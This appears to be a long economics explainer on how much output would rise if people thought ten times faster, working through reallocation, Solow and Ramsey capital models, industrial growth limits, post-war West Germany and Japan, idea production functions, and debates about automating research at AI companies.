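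The response took far longer on the cotton farms of the lower Mississippi. In 1927 the river flooded 26,000 square miles. Many Black farm workers left for good, some after white planters had forced them to work in relief camps. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) follows 163 counties from 1900 to 1970 and compares flooded counties with similar ones nearby that stayed dry. By 1930, the Black share of the population had fallen by 14% in the flooded counties relative to the others. Farm machinery had only regained its earlier level by then, but by 1940 the flooded counties were well ahead, and the gap kept growing. They had 0.04 more tractors per farm than the others in 1940 and 0.62 more in 1970.

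Counties near other southern rivers, which had not flooded, showed no such change. The availability of machines probably explains much of the delay, since a mechanical cotton picker came into use only decades after the flood, whereas the tomato harvester was ready when the braceros left. This is encouraging for a speed-up, because most labour-intensive methods need no invention. They are often old ones that people already know, such as hand kneading or a night shift.

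#### Why these cases are weak guides

All of these changes were small. Israel's labour force grew by 14%, and it would take almost 18 such waves in a row to make it ten times larger. A tenfold increase is far outside the range where Rybczynski's equations work, though 14% is well within it. A larger wave raised Israel's population by 78% between 1948 and 1951, but that is still far short of tenfold, and it barely changed the mix of skills.

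The changes were also local. Californian growers could buy harvesters from a country that had plenty of steel and engineers, and Israel could borrow from and trade with other countries. If everyone in the world sped up, there would be no unaffected economy to rely on in this way. Most of the studies also cover years in which firms were investing, so they can't separate the effect of using old machines better from the effect of buying new ones. The studies are good evidence for the direction of the response and how long it takes, but not for whether the gain from a tenfold speed-up would be 15% or 48%.

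### Why the gain comes only once

Moving a worker raises output only if the new job adds more than the old one did, so the gains stop once an hour of work earns the same at a desk and on a building site. Extra shifts are also limited, because a week has only 168 hours. At σ = 0.5, output in the example economy could rise to at most 1.93 times its original level, even if thinking were infinitely fast and every desk worker moved to physical work.

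The gain would take some years. Of the engineers who moved to Israel, 19% had a job in the highest-skilled category after six months and 43% after four years. Unemployment among the immigrants nearly tripled between 1989 and 1991 before falling. Fast thinkers would learn the theory of a new trade sooner, but they would need as much physical practice as before.

If a reallocation gain of one third arrives evenly over five years, it adds almost 6% a year to the usual 3%, so the economy grows by about 9% a year during that period. Growth returns to 3% in the sixth year, and after 20 years output is 2.4 times as large as at the start. Someone who mistook the faster growth for a lasting trend would expect it to be 5.7 times as large.

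## Adding the machines that fast workers would need

Once workers have moved and firms have changed their methods, the example economy produces about 1.6 times as much as before with the same machines. At σ = 0.5, each machine earns 2.5 times what it used to, so firms have good reason to buy more. Economists usually use a model that Robert Solow published in 1956 to calculate how far output would then rise and how long that would take.

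### The Solow model, one year at a time

In the model, people save a fixed fraction of output and firms spend the savings on capital. Some of the new capital replaces what has worn out, and the rest adds to the stock:

change in capital = saving rate × output − depreciation rate × capital

Suppose the example economy produces $90 billion a year with $400 billion of capital, and invests $32 billion. Depreciation of 5% uses up $20 billion of that, and the other $12 billion makes the capital stock 3% larger. Output also grows by 3%, so the ratio of capital to output stays the same. (A saving rate of 36% is high for a rich country, but any constant rate gives the same results for the comparisons below.)

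The calculation is simplest if all labour becomes ten times as effective and σ is 1. Output first jumps to 3.98 times its old level, or $358 billion. At the old saving rate, investment rises to $127 billion. Depreciation is still $20 billion, so capital grows by $107 billion, or 27%, in the first year. With a capital share of 0.4, this raises output by 10.7%. The usual growth in population and technology adds 1.8%, for total growth of 12.5%.

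Growth then slows because the economy has more machines to replace each year, and because each new machine adds less output than the last when workers already have more equipment. Growth falls to 5.8% after ten years and 3.9% after 25. It returns to 3% once output is ten times as high as on the *old path*, the path output would have followed without the speed-up.

Output eventually rises tenfold because of constant returns to scale. Ten times the effective labour and ten times the capital give ten times the output, whatever σ is. The ratio of capital to output is then the same as before, so the old saving rate is just enough to maintain it. The value of σ affects only how long the economy takes to reach that point.

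| Years after the speed-up | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first jump) | 3.98 times the old path | 2.17 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 25 | 8.4 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 7.1 |
| End point | 10 | 10 | 10 |

At σ = 0.3 the first jump leaves little extra output to invest, so growth starts at 6.8% instead of 12.5%. It also lasts much longer, and is still 6.3% after 25 years. Only the σ = 0 case never reaches the common end point, because the first jump is zero and, with a fixed saving rate, there is never any extra output to pay for the machines.

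Pay recovers as machines arrive. At σ = 0.5, it drops to 47% of its old level after the first jump, but returns to its old path within about five years. It ends up ten times higher per calendar day, which only restores the old pay per subjective hour. At σ = 0.3, the recovery takes about 35 years. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because machine owners would receive nearly all of the economy's income at very high rates of return, and might well save more of it than people do now.

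### If hands do not speed up

Output reaches ten times the old path only if physical work speeds up along with thinking. If half of all pay is for thinking and σ is 1, labour as a whole becomes 10^0.5, or 3.2, times as effective. Output first jumps to 2.0 times the old path, then reaches 2.5 times after ten years and 2.8 times after 25. By the same argument as before, it ends at 3.2 times.

Output ends lower still in the case from the previous step, where desk-based thinking earns a third of income and half of the desk workers take physical jobs. At σ = 0.5, output starts at 1.59 times the old path and reaches 2.0 times after ten years, 2.3 after 25 and eventually 2.6. Growth in the first year is 6% instead of 12.5%. At σ = 0.3, output rises from 1.36 to 2.3 times the old path.

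### How quickly people save

The timing in these tables depends heavily on how people save. In 1963 the economist Ryuzo Sato calculated that an economy with a fixed saving rate needs 30 years to complete half of its adjustment and 100 years to complete nine tenths. The example economy adjusts faster, with the gap between its ratio of capital to output and the old ratio halving every 14 years.

The difference comes mostly from how each calculation treats depreciation. Sato fixed the share of output that goes to additional machines, while the example fixes the share that goes to all investment, including replacements. After a speed-up, output is high but there are still few machines to replace, so the example's rule leaves much more for additional ones. Under Sato's rule, the gap in the example economy would halve every 39 years, and output at σ = 1 would be 5.2 times the old path after ten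 years instead of 6.6 times.

King and Rebelo (1989), in *Transitional Dynamics and Economic Growth in the Neoclassical Model*, doubted that people would save at a fixed rate, so they modeled families who weigh consumption today against consumption later. In most of their calculations the adjustment was very quick. It took decades only when people were much less willing to move consumption from one year to another than economists generally believe.

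### Impatience and the return on capital

King and Rebelo's families follow a rule that goes back to the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + θ × g

The yearly return on capital after depreciation is r, and ρ (rho) is impatience, the rate at which people discount the future just because it is later. The growth of consumption per person is g, and θ (theta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. People save more when r is above the right-hand side and less when it is below. *The AI Industrial Explosion* reports estimates of θ from about 1 to 2.

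With ρ at 1%, θ at 1.5 and g at 2%, the required return is 4%. This matches the example economy, where owners receive 40% of $90 billion, or 9% of their $400 billion of capital, and lose 5% to depreciation. After the first jump at σ = 1, the same capital earns 36% before depreciation and 31% after. The families in the model would cut their consumption at first and then let it grow by (31 − 1) ÷ 1.5, or 20%, a year. The return would fall as machines accumulated, until it reached 4% again and output was ten times what it would have been on the old path.

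This assumes that people discount the future by calendar time. Suppose instead that they discount it by 1% for each year they experience. They experience ten years per calendar year, so ρ becomes 10% and the required return rises to 13%. The growth term is still 3%, because consumption grows by 2% per calendar year in the long run however fast people experience time.

Before depreciation, capital now has to earn 18% instead of 9%. Firms therefore stop adding machines when the ratio of capital to output is half what it used to be, and at σ = 1 output ends at

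10 × (9 ÷ 18)^(0.4 ÷ 0.6) = 6.3 times the old path

The result is 6.0 if θ is 1 and 6.5 if θ is 2. A lower σ weakens the effect because firms then find it harder to make do with fewer machines. At σ = 0.5, the end point is 7.2. But if only desk-based thinking speeds up, the end point falls from 2.6 to 1.9, which removes most of the gain from adding machines.

The case for subjective discounting is that people are impatient partly because they dislike waiting. If a sped-up investor puts money into a factory that opens in two years, the wait feels like 20 years to her, so it would probably bother her more than a two-year wait does now.

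But people also discount the future because they may not live to enjoy it, or because a fire or flood may destroy what they have built. Those risks would stay the same per calendar year if lifespans stayed the same in calendar years. People would also have more subjective years of retirement to provide for, though they would not need more food. If half of today's ρ of 1% comes from calendar risks and half from how long the wait feels, ρ becomes 5.5% and output at σ = 1 eventually reaches 7.6 times its old path.

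Competition also favours patient savers. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of two equal countries that could each grow by 80% a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first produces twice as much as the second after two years. Returns after a speed-up would be lower than that, but over several decades the most patient savers would still come to own most of the machines, and the required return would gradually fall towards the return they require. The tenfold end point is therefore more plausible as a very long-run result than as a forecast for the first 25 years.

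### Machines take time to build

Output cannot go straight from the first jump to the end point, because the missing capital takes time to build. In the example economy at σ = 1, reaching the end point would take $3,600 billion of new capital. The economy produces only $358 billion a year, so building that capital would take about ten years of its entire output, leaving nothing for consumption. An estimate that reaches the end point in the first few years omits this delay.

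In the Solow model, every dollar of investment becomes working equipment on the day a firm spends it, which is a milder version of the same mistake. Most factories take one to two years to build. Tesla's factory in Shanghai took 168 days, which is about as fast as anyone builds a large plant. Machines can take from a few weeks to more than a year to arrive. Faster thinking would shorten these times only a little, as with the house in the earlier step.

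*The AI Industrial Explosion* points out that the average wait between spending and opening is about half the construction time, because builders lay the foundations at the start but install the last equipment just before opening. A two-year project therefore delays the average dollar by about a year. With a one-year delay, the example economy at σ = 1 grows by its usual 3% in the first year after the jump, since the only factories that open are those firms had already paid for. After ten years, output is 6.3 times the old path, compared with 6.6 times without the delay. The end point does not change.

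The delay is worse when there are too few factories to make the machines, as is now the case with robots. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, robot output has been doubling about every three years and can't rise much above that trend until new factories open. Most parts are easy to get, but makers of high-precision gears can supply only enough for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. That is about 30 times current production, so a gear shortage would come later.

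### How fast industry can reproduce itself

The Solow model has only one product, which people can either consume or install as a machine. Real economies make many products, and some, such as legal advice, can't be turned into machines. Making more ovens requires steelworks and machine shops first. Input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, show how much this matters.

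Suppose a group of factories worth $2 million can make $1 million of new factories a year, after paying for materials and replacing what wears out. If the owners reinvest everything, the group grows by 50% a year. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest possible growth when many industries supply one another. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses his method, and assumes free labour, to get growth rates of 0.61 and 0.85 a year. The table shows how these rates fall once the estimate includes the cost of the robots and computers that do the work, and then other costs and delays.

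| What the estimate includes | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 a year | 0.85 a year |
| The cost of robots and computers | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Twice the equipment for mining, and costlier energy | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Waiting for construction and delivery | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| People consuming part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 |

These rates are continuously compounded, so the economy doubles every 1.2 years at 0.59 and every three years at 0.23. Each row includes the effects in the rows above it. The waiting times are six months for buildings and one month for equipment, which builders today could rarely achieve. The last row is the least certain because it depends on the same guesses about saving as Ramsey's rule.

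In an economy growing this fast, machinery would make up 17% of output, compared with 1% in the United States now, and metals would rise from less than 1% to nearly 7%. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long the shift to such an economy would take, using energy production as a rough measure of the economy's size. Even if Americans reinvested everything beyond their present consumption, energy production would take at least two years to double. If they reinvested 30% of output and new capital took six months to come into use, the first doubling would take 5.3 years and the second about three more. Both figures assume that plants run day and night.

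In the example economy at σ = 1, the capital stock doubles in a little over three years. That is too fast by the American estimates, and growth of 12.5% in the first year is not believable even with ten times the effective labour. If only desk-based thinking speeds up, capital grows by less than 8% a year. Industry could easily build capital at that rate, so the limits in this case are saving and physical labour.

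Two publications from the research group Forethought predict far faster industrial growth than in the example economy. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate that a fully automated economy would double in about a year, which is similar to the estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that explosive industrial expansion is likely once AI can do the work of human researchers. Both publications are about economies that can manufacture their workers, which people who think faster still could not do.

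Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, explains that building many more factories today would be pointless because nobody would be free to staff them. Americans therefore consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of their investment replaces worn-out capital. Binder adds that a few tasks only people can do would not delay an automated economy's growth for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short, because workers from the other 19 could switch to it.

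The same reasoning gives a much smaller number for a cognition speed-up. In the example economy, 44% of workers do physical jobs. The other 56% do desk work, and after the speed-up a tenth of them could do all of it. Producing the old output would then take half of the workforce, so if each product needs fixed amounts of labour, output can only double before the economy runs out of workers. The end points of 2.3 and 2.6 are a little higher than two because additional machines partly replace physical work.

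### Land and minerals

So far, all of the example economy's capital has been equipment that firms can buy more of. If some of it is land, output ends lower. Suppose land earns 0.1 of all income and produced equipment earns the other 0.3. At σ = 1, output then ends at 7.2 times the old path (10^(0.6 ÷ 0.7)) instead of ten times. If only desk-based thinking speeds up and σ is 0.5, the end point falls from 2.6 to 2.1 times the old path.

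The omission is easier to see in a single industry than in total output. If output rose tenfold and the mix of products stayed the same, farmers would harvest ten times as much wheat from the same fields. In practice, people would buy relatively more of the products that need little land, and rents would rise.

Minerals are a smaller problem than land. Mining makes up only about 1% of American output, so even large increases in its costs have little effect on the total. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc producers would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne after several doublings of the economy, as they moved to poorer ores. Together with similar changes in other mines, this lowers the maximum growth rate by only about 0.02 a year.

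Oil is the exception, because people have already extracted about half of what is recoverable, and building enough capital for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the rest. Switching entirely to electricity from solar panels and batteries would lower the maximum growth rate from 0.79 to 0.45 a year, and switching to nuclear power would lower it to 0.50. An economy heading for 2.6 times the old path might avoid the worst of this shortage for some decades, but one heading for ten times the old path would face it within ten years.

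### West Germany and Japan after 1945

After the Second World War, West Germany and Japan had plenty of skilled workers and too little working equipment. Gilchrist and Williams (2004), in *Transition Dynamics in Vintage Capital Models*, put each country's loss of capital at 20 to 25%. About 10 million people moved to West Germany by 1953, raising its population by a quarter, and 8 million returned to Japan. In the 1950s and 1960s, income per person rose by more than 5% a year in West Germany and more than 8% in Japan, compared with 2% in the United States.

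This looks like just what the Solow model predicts for an economy that is short of machines. The details fit much less well.

| Average growth per year | 1950–60 | 1960–79 | 1979–89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany: output per worker | 6.6% | 4.6% | 2.1% |
| West Germany: capital per worker | 4.5% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| West Germany: total factor productivity | 4.8% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| Japan: output per worker | 5.5% | 7.0% | 3.2% |
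| Japan: capital per worker | 1.5% | 10.4% | 5.0% |
| Japan: total factor productivity | 4.9% | 2.8% | 1.2% |

In the 1950s, capital per worker grew more slowly than output per worker in both West Germany and Japan. If missing machines had been the main problem, it would have grown faster from the start. Business investment should also have been highest at the beginning, when machines were scarcest, but it rose from 14% of output in the 1950s to 17% in the 1960s in West Germany, and from 19% to 26% in Japan.

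The shortage was also too small. By the early 1950s each country had about 20% less capital than it needed. In the example economy, a shortage of that size lowers output by 9% and adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

King and Rebelo asked how scarce capital would have had to be to explain Japan's low output per person in 1950, which was 19% of the American level. If capital earns a third of income and missing machines explain the whole gap, each Japanese machine must have earned about 28 times as much as an American one. They calculated that interest rates in Japan would have had to be nearly 500% a year. In the 1950s shareholders earned 28% a year in Japan and 25% in West Germany, compared with an average of 15% in six other rich countries.

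In *Understanding West German Economic Growth in the 1950s*, Eichengreen and Ritschl (2008) found that most of West Germany's industrial equipment had survived. In 1948 industry had 13% more capital than in 1936, though less than at its wartime peak. Total output that year was only 64% of the 1938 level. From 1944 Allied bombers had concentrated on railways, power supplies and fuel plants, so coal no longer reached the factories that needed it. Output grew by 8.0% a year between 1950 and 1960 as the economy regained its old efficiency, then by 3.5% a year until 1973. Britain, which had suffered far less disruption, grew by about 3% a year in both periods.

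Economic historians have proposed other explanations for West Germany's fast growth in the 1950s. Peter Temin emphasised the movement of workers out of farming, and Mancur Olson thought that defeat had broken up the interest groups that held back growth. Eichengreen and Ritschl calculate that the move out of farming added at most 0.7 percentage points a year to West German growth, even if those workers had produced nothing on the farms. They also found much more continuity in German cartels, unions and regulations than Olson's theory allows. Across 15 European countries, those whose output had fallen furthest between 1941 and 1946 grew faster in the 1950s, and this accounted for most of West Germany's lead in growth.

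Vonyó (2008), in *Post-war reconstruction and the Golden Age of economic growth*, followed countries over time and also concluded that reconstruction explains most of the growth of the leading Western economies in the 1950s and 1960s. In poorer members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, modernisation mattered more. Reconstruction here means a return to the earlier trend, which does not always require new machines, since reopening a railway can put a hundred idle factories back to work.

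Gilchrist and Williams give machines a larger role because the new ones were better as well as more numerous. In their model, a firm decides how many workers a machine needs when it buys the machine and can't change this later. Firms first buy fairly cheap machines to put more people to work, and only later give each worker more equipment. This reproduces the slow start of investment in both countries. It also suggests that a speed-up would raise output more slowly than the Solow model predicts, since firms could make full use of fast workers only after replacing their old machines.

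The post-war recoveries are therefore weak evidence of how much output ten times the effective labour could add. A speed-up would create a far greater shortage of machines than the war did. But it would not disrupt railways or coal deliveries to factories, so it would offer none of the quick gains from repair that gave West Germany much of its 8% growth.

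## Adding faster research

When only desk-based thinking speeds up, building more machines eventually raises output to 2.6 times the old path. Growth then returns to 3% a year, and two of those three percentage points come from better technology. But researchers would also think ten times faster, so technology should improve sooner than on the old path.

### The idea production function

Economists treat research as a kind of production whose output is better technology:

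growth of technology = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the technology people already have, measured so that 1% more of it eventually raises output per person by 1%. R is research effort, the number of researchers multiplied by how much each gets done in a calendar year. The constant θ only sets the units and is unrelated to the θ in Ramsey's rule.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well people can do research in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers improve technology twice as fast. If λ is 0.75, they improve it only about 1.7 times as fast, because some of them make the same discoveries, which economists call "stepping on toes".

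The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder research becomes as technology advances. If β is 3, once technology is twice as good, the next 1% improvement takes eight times (2^3) as much effort. This is called the "fishing out" effect because people tend to find the easy ideas first.

Technology can grow at a steady rate only if effort rises fast enough to offset the growing difficulty:

steady growth of technology = λ × growth of effort ÷ β

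With λ = 1 and β = 3, the example economy needs 6% more research effort every year to keep technology growing by 2%. Population growth supplies one of those six percentage points. The other five have to come from moving a larger share of people and money into research each year, which can't go on forever, with or without a speed-up.

### Where the value of β comes from

The usual source is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They measured research effort by dividing research spending by the pay of skilled workers. They found that effort had risen about twentyfold since the 1930s, while technology improved no faster than before. Doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

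*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that research effort grew by an average of 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015, roughly three times as fast as technology. This gives a β of 3.1 if λ is 1. If λ is 0.75, stepping on toes explains part of the slowdown and β falls to 2.4.

In an Epoch AI podcast, the economist Phil Trammell describes a paper that explains the same history differently. James Bessen and a co-author deny that ideas have become harder to find, and think companies spend a growing share of their research budgets on taking customers from one another. Trammell's example is a company like Amazon, which can justify spending billions of dollars on logistics even if its customers would be only slightly worse off shopping at Walmart. If Bessen is right, β is below 3 and faster research would have a larger lasting effect. But, as with the hedge fund that sends its analysts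 into the time chamber, much of the extra effort might go into the same competition.

Trammell is not sure that Bessen is right, but he doubts that β is the same in every period. Michael Kremer estimated that over most of the last million years, doubling the population doubled the rate of progress, which would put β near 0. Progress then mostly meant finding ways to feed more people, whereas modern research creates new and better products, so Trammell thinks the two periods are hard to compare. A β of 3 describes the past century, so using it to estimate the effect of a speed-up assumes that the next century will be similar.

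Trammell also mentions models in which profit is the main limit on research. In these models, an inventor needs to stay ahead of rivals long enough to recover the cost of the invention. If everyone thought ten times faster, rivals would copy a product sooner, though a 20-year patent would still last 20 calendar years. He thinks the lack of researchers is closer to being the main limit, as the formula assumes.

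### Ten times the research effort

Suppose that research consists only of thinking and that λ = 1. The speed-up then raises research effort tenfold, and effort keeps growing by 6% a year afterward.

| Years after the speed-up | Growth of technology per year | Technology compared with the old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.00 times |
| 1 | 13% | 1.15 |
| 5 | 6% | 1.49 |
| 10 | 4% | 1.72 |
| 25 | 2.5% | 2.00 |
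| 50 | 2.1% | 2.12 |
| End point | 2% | 2.15 |

After 25 years, technology is twice as good as it would have been, so each further improvement takes eight times as much effort as on the old path. Researchers supply ten times as much effort, so technology grows 10 ÷ 8, or 1.25, times as fast as before. Once technology is 10^(1/3), or about 2.15, times as good as it would have been, each improvement takes ten times as much effort. Growth then returns to its old rate, but technology stays 2.15 times as good.

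Output takes longer to respond because new technology needs new machines. With a labour share of 0.6 and σ = 1, technology growth of 20% contributes only about 12 percentage points to output growth at first, and the rest follows as firms invest.

Leaving out the last term of the formula turns this level effect into a growth effect. The formula then predicts that technology will grow by 20% a year forever and be 95 times as good after 25 years. The correct figure is about 3.3 times, including the growth that would have happened anyway. Applying the shortened formula to the past shows the error. If effort alone set the growth rate, technology would now be growing 20 times as fast as in the 1930s, because research effort has risen twentyfold since then, but growth has not sped up that much.

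William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse illustrate the difference with the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper copier, which went on sale in 1959. It saved researchers, including those designing the next copier, trips to the library. Their research went a little faster from then on but did not keep getting faster.

Technology can keep growing ten times as fast only if research effort keeps rising. Using λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that ten years of such growth would require effort to jump about 21-fold at the start and then grow by 40% a year, reaching about 620 times its original level by the end of the decade. Thinking ten times faster would raise effort only once, by at most tenfold.

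### Research also needs experiments

A baker can think of a new recipe in minutes, but the test loaf still has to rise. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore split research effort into thinking, C, and physical inputs such as laboratory work and equipment, P:

R = C^0.7 × P^0.3

The 0.7 comes from US National Science Foundation data, in which pay makes up about 70% of research spending. With that exponent, thinking ten times faster raises research effort by a factor of 10^0.7, or about 5. In the example economy, technology growth then starts at 10% a year instead of 20% and falls to 3.6% after ten years. The lasting gain is a factor of 1.71.

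The exponent of 0.7 is probably too high for faster thinking, because researchers' pay also covers preparing samples, collecting specimens and talking to colleagues. If the exponent for thinking is 0.5, effort rises 3.2 times and the lasting gain is a factor of 1.47.

The formula also assumes that σ between thinking and physical inputs is 1, so enough thought can make up for any shortage of equipment. The next table keeps the weight of thinking at 0.7 but uses lower values of σ. It also shows the results if laboratories eventually have 2.6 times as much equipment as on the old path, in line with the rest of the economy.

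| σ in research | Effort with the old equipment | Lasting gain | Effort with 2.6 times the equipment | Lasting gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 times | 1.71 times | 6.7 times | 1.88 times |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.39 | 5.4 | 1.75 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.19 | 4.2 | 1.61 |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.0 | 1.00 | 2.6 | 1.38 |

In the first few years, research could speed up a lot or hardly at all, depending on σ. After several decades, σ matters much less, because new equipment removes most of the shortage. If thinking has a weight of 0.7, a reasonable central figure for the lasting gain is a factor of about 1.75. Multiplying this by the 2.6 from adding machines puts output at about 4.6 times the old path in the very long run.

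MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons why a shortage of equipment might do less harm than it seems. Researchers could get more out of old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend far longer choosing which experiments to run. Mathematics and computer science could also advance quickly even if drug research was held up by clinical trials. But MacAskill and Moorhouse caution that an industry may shrink as a share of the economy when it becomes more productive, so rapid progress in a few fields adds less to total output than a simple average suggests.

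These arguments are about AI systems whose numbers could grow millions of times over. A tenfold speed-up would leave much less spare thinking for perfecting each experiment, so the arguments apply less strongly here.

### Ten times faster or ten times as many

The exponent λ lowers the value of extra researchers but not of extra speed, because thinking faster doesn't add people who might duplicate each other's work. The lowest value mentioned in the discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, an online post from 2025, is 0.4, which apparently comes from studies of software engineering. At that value, the output of 50 times as many researchers equals that of the original group working about five times faster (50^0.4 = 4.8). Ten times as many researchers are equivalent to a speed-up of only 2.5 times.

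The choice of λ also changes the value of β that fits the past. In the example economy, effort grows three times as fast as technology, so β must be three times λ. The table compares the lasting gains, again for research that consists only of thinking.

| λ | β | Ten times as many researchers | Researchers ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.15 times | 2.15 times |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 2.15 | 2.8 |
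| 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.15 | 6.8 |

If λ is low, research slowed down in the past mainly because researchers got in one another's way, and fewer of the good ideas have been used up. Faster researchers could then go much further than a larger number of ordinary ones, but they would take longer to get there. In the bottom row, technology after 25 years is 3.9 times as good as on the old path.

The bottom row is probably too optimistic. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that about half of the apparent stepping on toes comes from a fall in average ability as less talented people become researchers. That would put λ closer to 1. Trammell also thinks large teams are inefficient mainly because information moves slowly between brains. Sped-up researchers would still talk at the old speed, so this problem would feel ten times worse to them, and speed would help most in work that one person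 can do alone.

### The argument about AI laboratories

The effect of faster thinking on research currently matters most to people who study AI companies. AI systems may soon do most of the thinking in AI research, while the number of chips available for experiments grows much more slowly.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, compares an imaginary company whose staff are slower than today's with an ordinary AI company of the near future and with one that has automated its research.

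| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | The median at a leading AI company | A normal mix, after rapid hiring | The level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

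The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip. AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year in which its AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. All three companies have the same total computing power, so they differ only in the thinking they can do.

Greenblatt, who wrote most of the post, guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's week of work in at most a tenth of its year. He argues that if losing that much thinking slows progress at least tenfold, gaining a similar amount should speed it up at least tenfold. His best guess is that AutomatedCorp would make progress 20 times faster.

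He allows for stepping on toes by changing staff fivefold in one direction and fiftyfold in the other. This roughly equals using a λ of 0.7 for the first change and 0.3 for the second, so that each multiplies effort by about three. One commenter still thought a factor of 10 was more likely than a factor of 20, because a thousand research groups might make the same 20 discoveries 50 times over.

The comparison adapts easily to a tenfold speed-up if NormalCorp's staff have either five weeks or ten years to do a year's research, with the same total computing power. With an exponent of 0.7 on thinking, having five weeks divides research effort by 5 and having ten years multiplies it by 5. With σ = 0.3, having five weeks cuts effort by 88%, while having ten years raises it by only 67%. A low σ therefore implies that people happen to think at about the speed where going faster stops being useful.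 Greenblatt and Lifland see no reason to expect such a coincidence. Beings who thought 50 times slower than people could wrongly make the same assumption about their own speed.

One reason might be that a company that divides its budget sensibly between staff and chips has no great surplus of either, so a large increase or decrease in either upsets the balance. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat, where a hundredth of the usual water ruins the harvest but a hundred times as much hardly improves it. They doubt that research works this way, because the computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years and researchers stayed useful throughout.

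#### Methods built for today's ratio

A commenter replied that this growth did not happen all at once, so laboratories had time to adapt. SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher and would not know how to use them. It couldn't complete a normal training run, which takes more than a week. If AI research had developed under those conditions, companies would have automated the search for good settings long ago and built training runs that finish in a day. Such a company would still be slower than NormalCorp, but nobody can say by how much, so the intuition behind the factor of ten becomes much weaker.

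Greenblatt's point about slower beings partly resolves this problem, since those beings would have had their whole history to adapt. The commenter also accepted that AutomatedCorp would probably overcome the problem, because it would have plenty of thinking time to redesign its methods. The same would be true of people who thought ten times faster. They would start with laboratories designed for slower minds, but they could plan new ones in little calendar time.

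Other commenters argued that total computing power is the wrong measure. Ideas that work in small AI models often fail in large ones, so researchers need to experiment on models close in size to the best current ones, which keep growing. One asked whether anybody could have invented today's reasoning models by experimenting only on GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. Greenblatt thought this went too far, because several methods first developed on small models are still in use.

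An experiment at Anthropic gives some support to both sides. The task was to find ways for a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. AI agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work, about ten times as many hours as two people work in a week. The agents designed all their experiments, although people chose the problem and the scoring. But their result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

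#### Estimating the limit from company data

The two conflicting estimates of σ between thinking and computing power come from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, which uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The paper estimates σ from how companies responded to changing prices. Computing has become far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so if computing and thinking replace each other easily, companies should have bought much more computing power per employee.

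They did, and the first model gives a σ of 2.58. The second model counts experiments the size of the best current AI models instead of units of computing power. Those AI models grew faster than computing became cheaper, so the cost of one such experiment rose faster than pay. The second model's estimate of σ is −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

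If thinking and computing power start with equal weights, thinking ten times faster multiplies research effort by 4.6 under the first estimate and leaves it unchanged under the second. The data are too limited to show which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for the computing power that companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the companies used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is a particular problem for the second model because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed.

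#### What happened in 2026

Newer evidence comes from AI taking over more of the work. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The company's own models rated the work, and people supervised it. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the figure as a sign of the pace of development, but it doesn't measure how fast research goes. By Amdahl's law, research would be only 1.35 times as fast if that 26% had taken no time and nothing else had changed. Claude also helps with much of the work that people lead, so the effect could be larger.

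Staff surveys are a direct but not very reliable way to measure speed. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were poorly framed.

Kwa points out that if coding and other research work had to stay in fixed proportions, and coding initially took half the time, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. Anthropic's volume of code rose eightfold, so either the proportions are flexible or much of the extra code adds little to the research.

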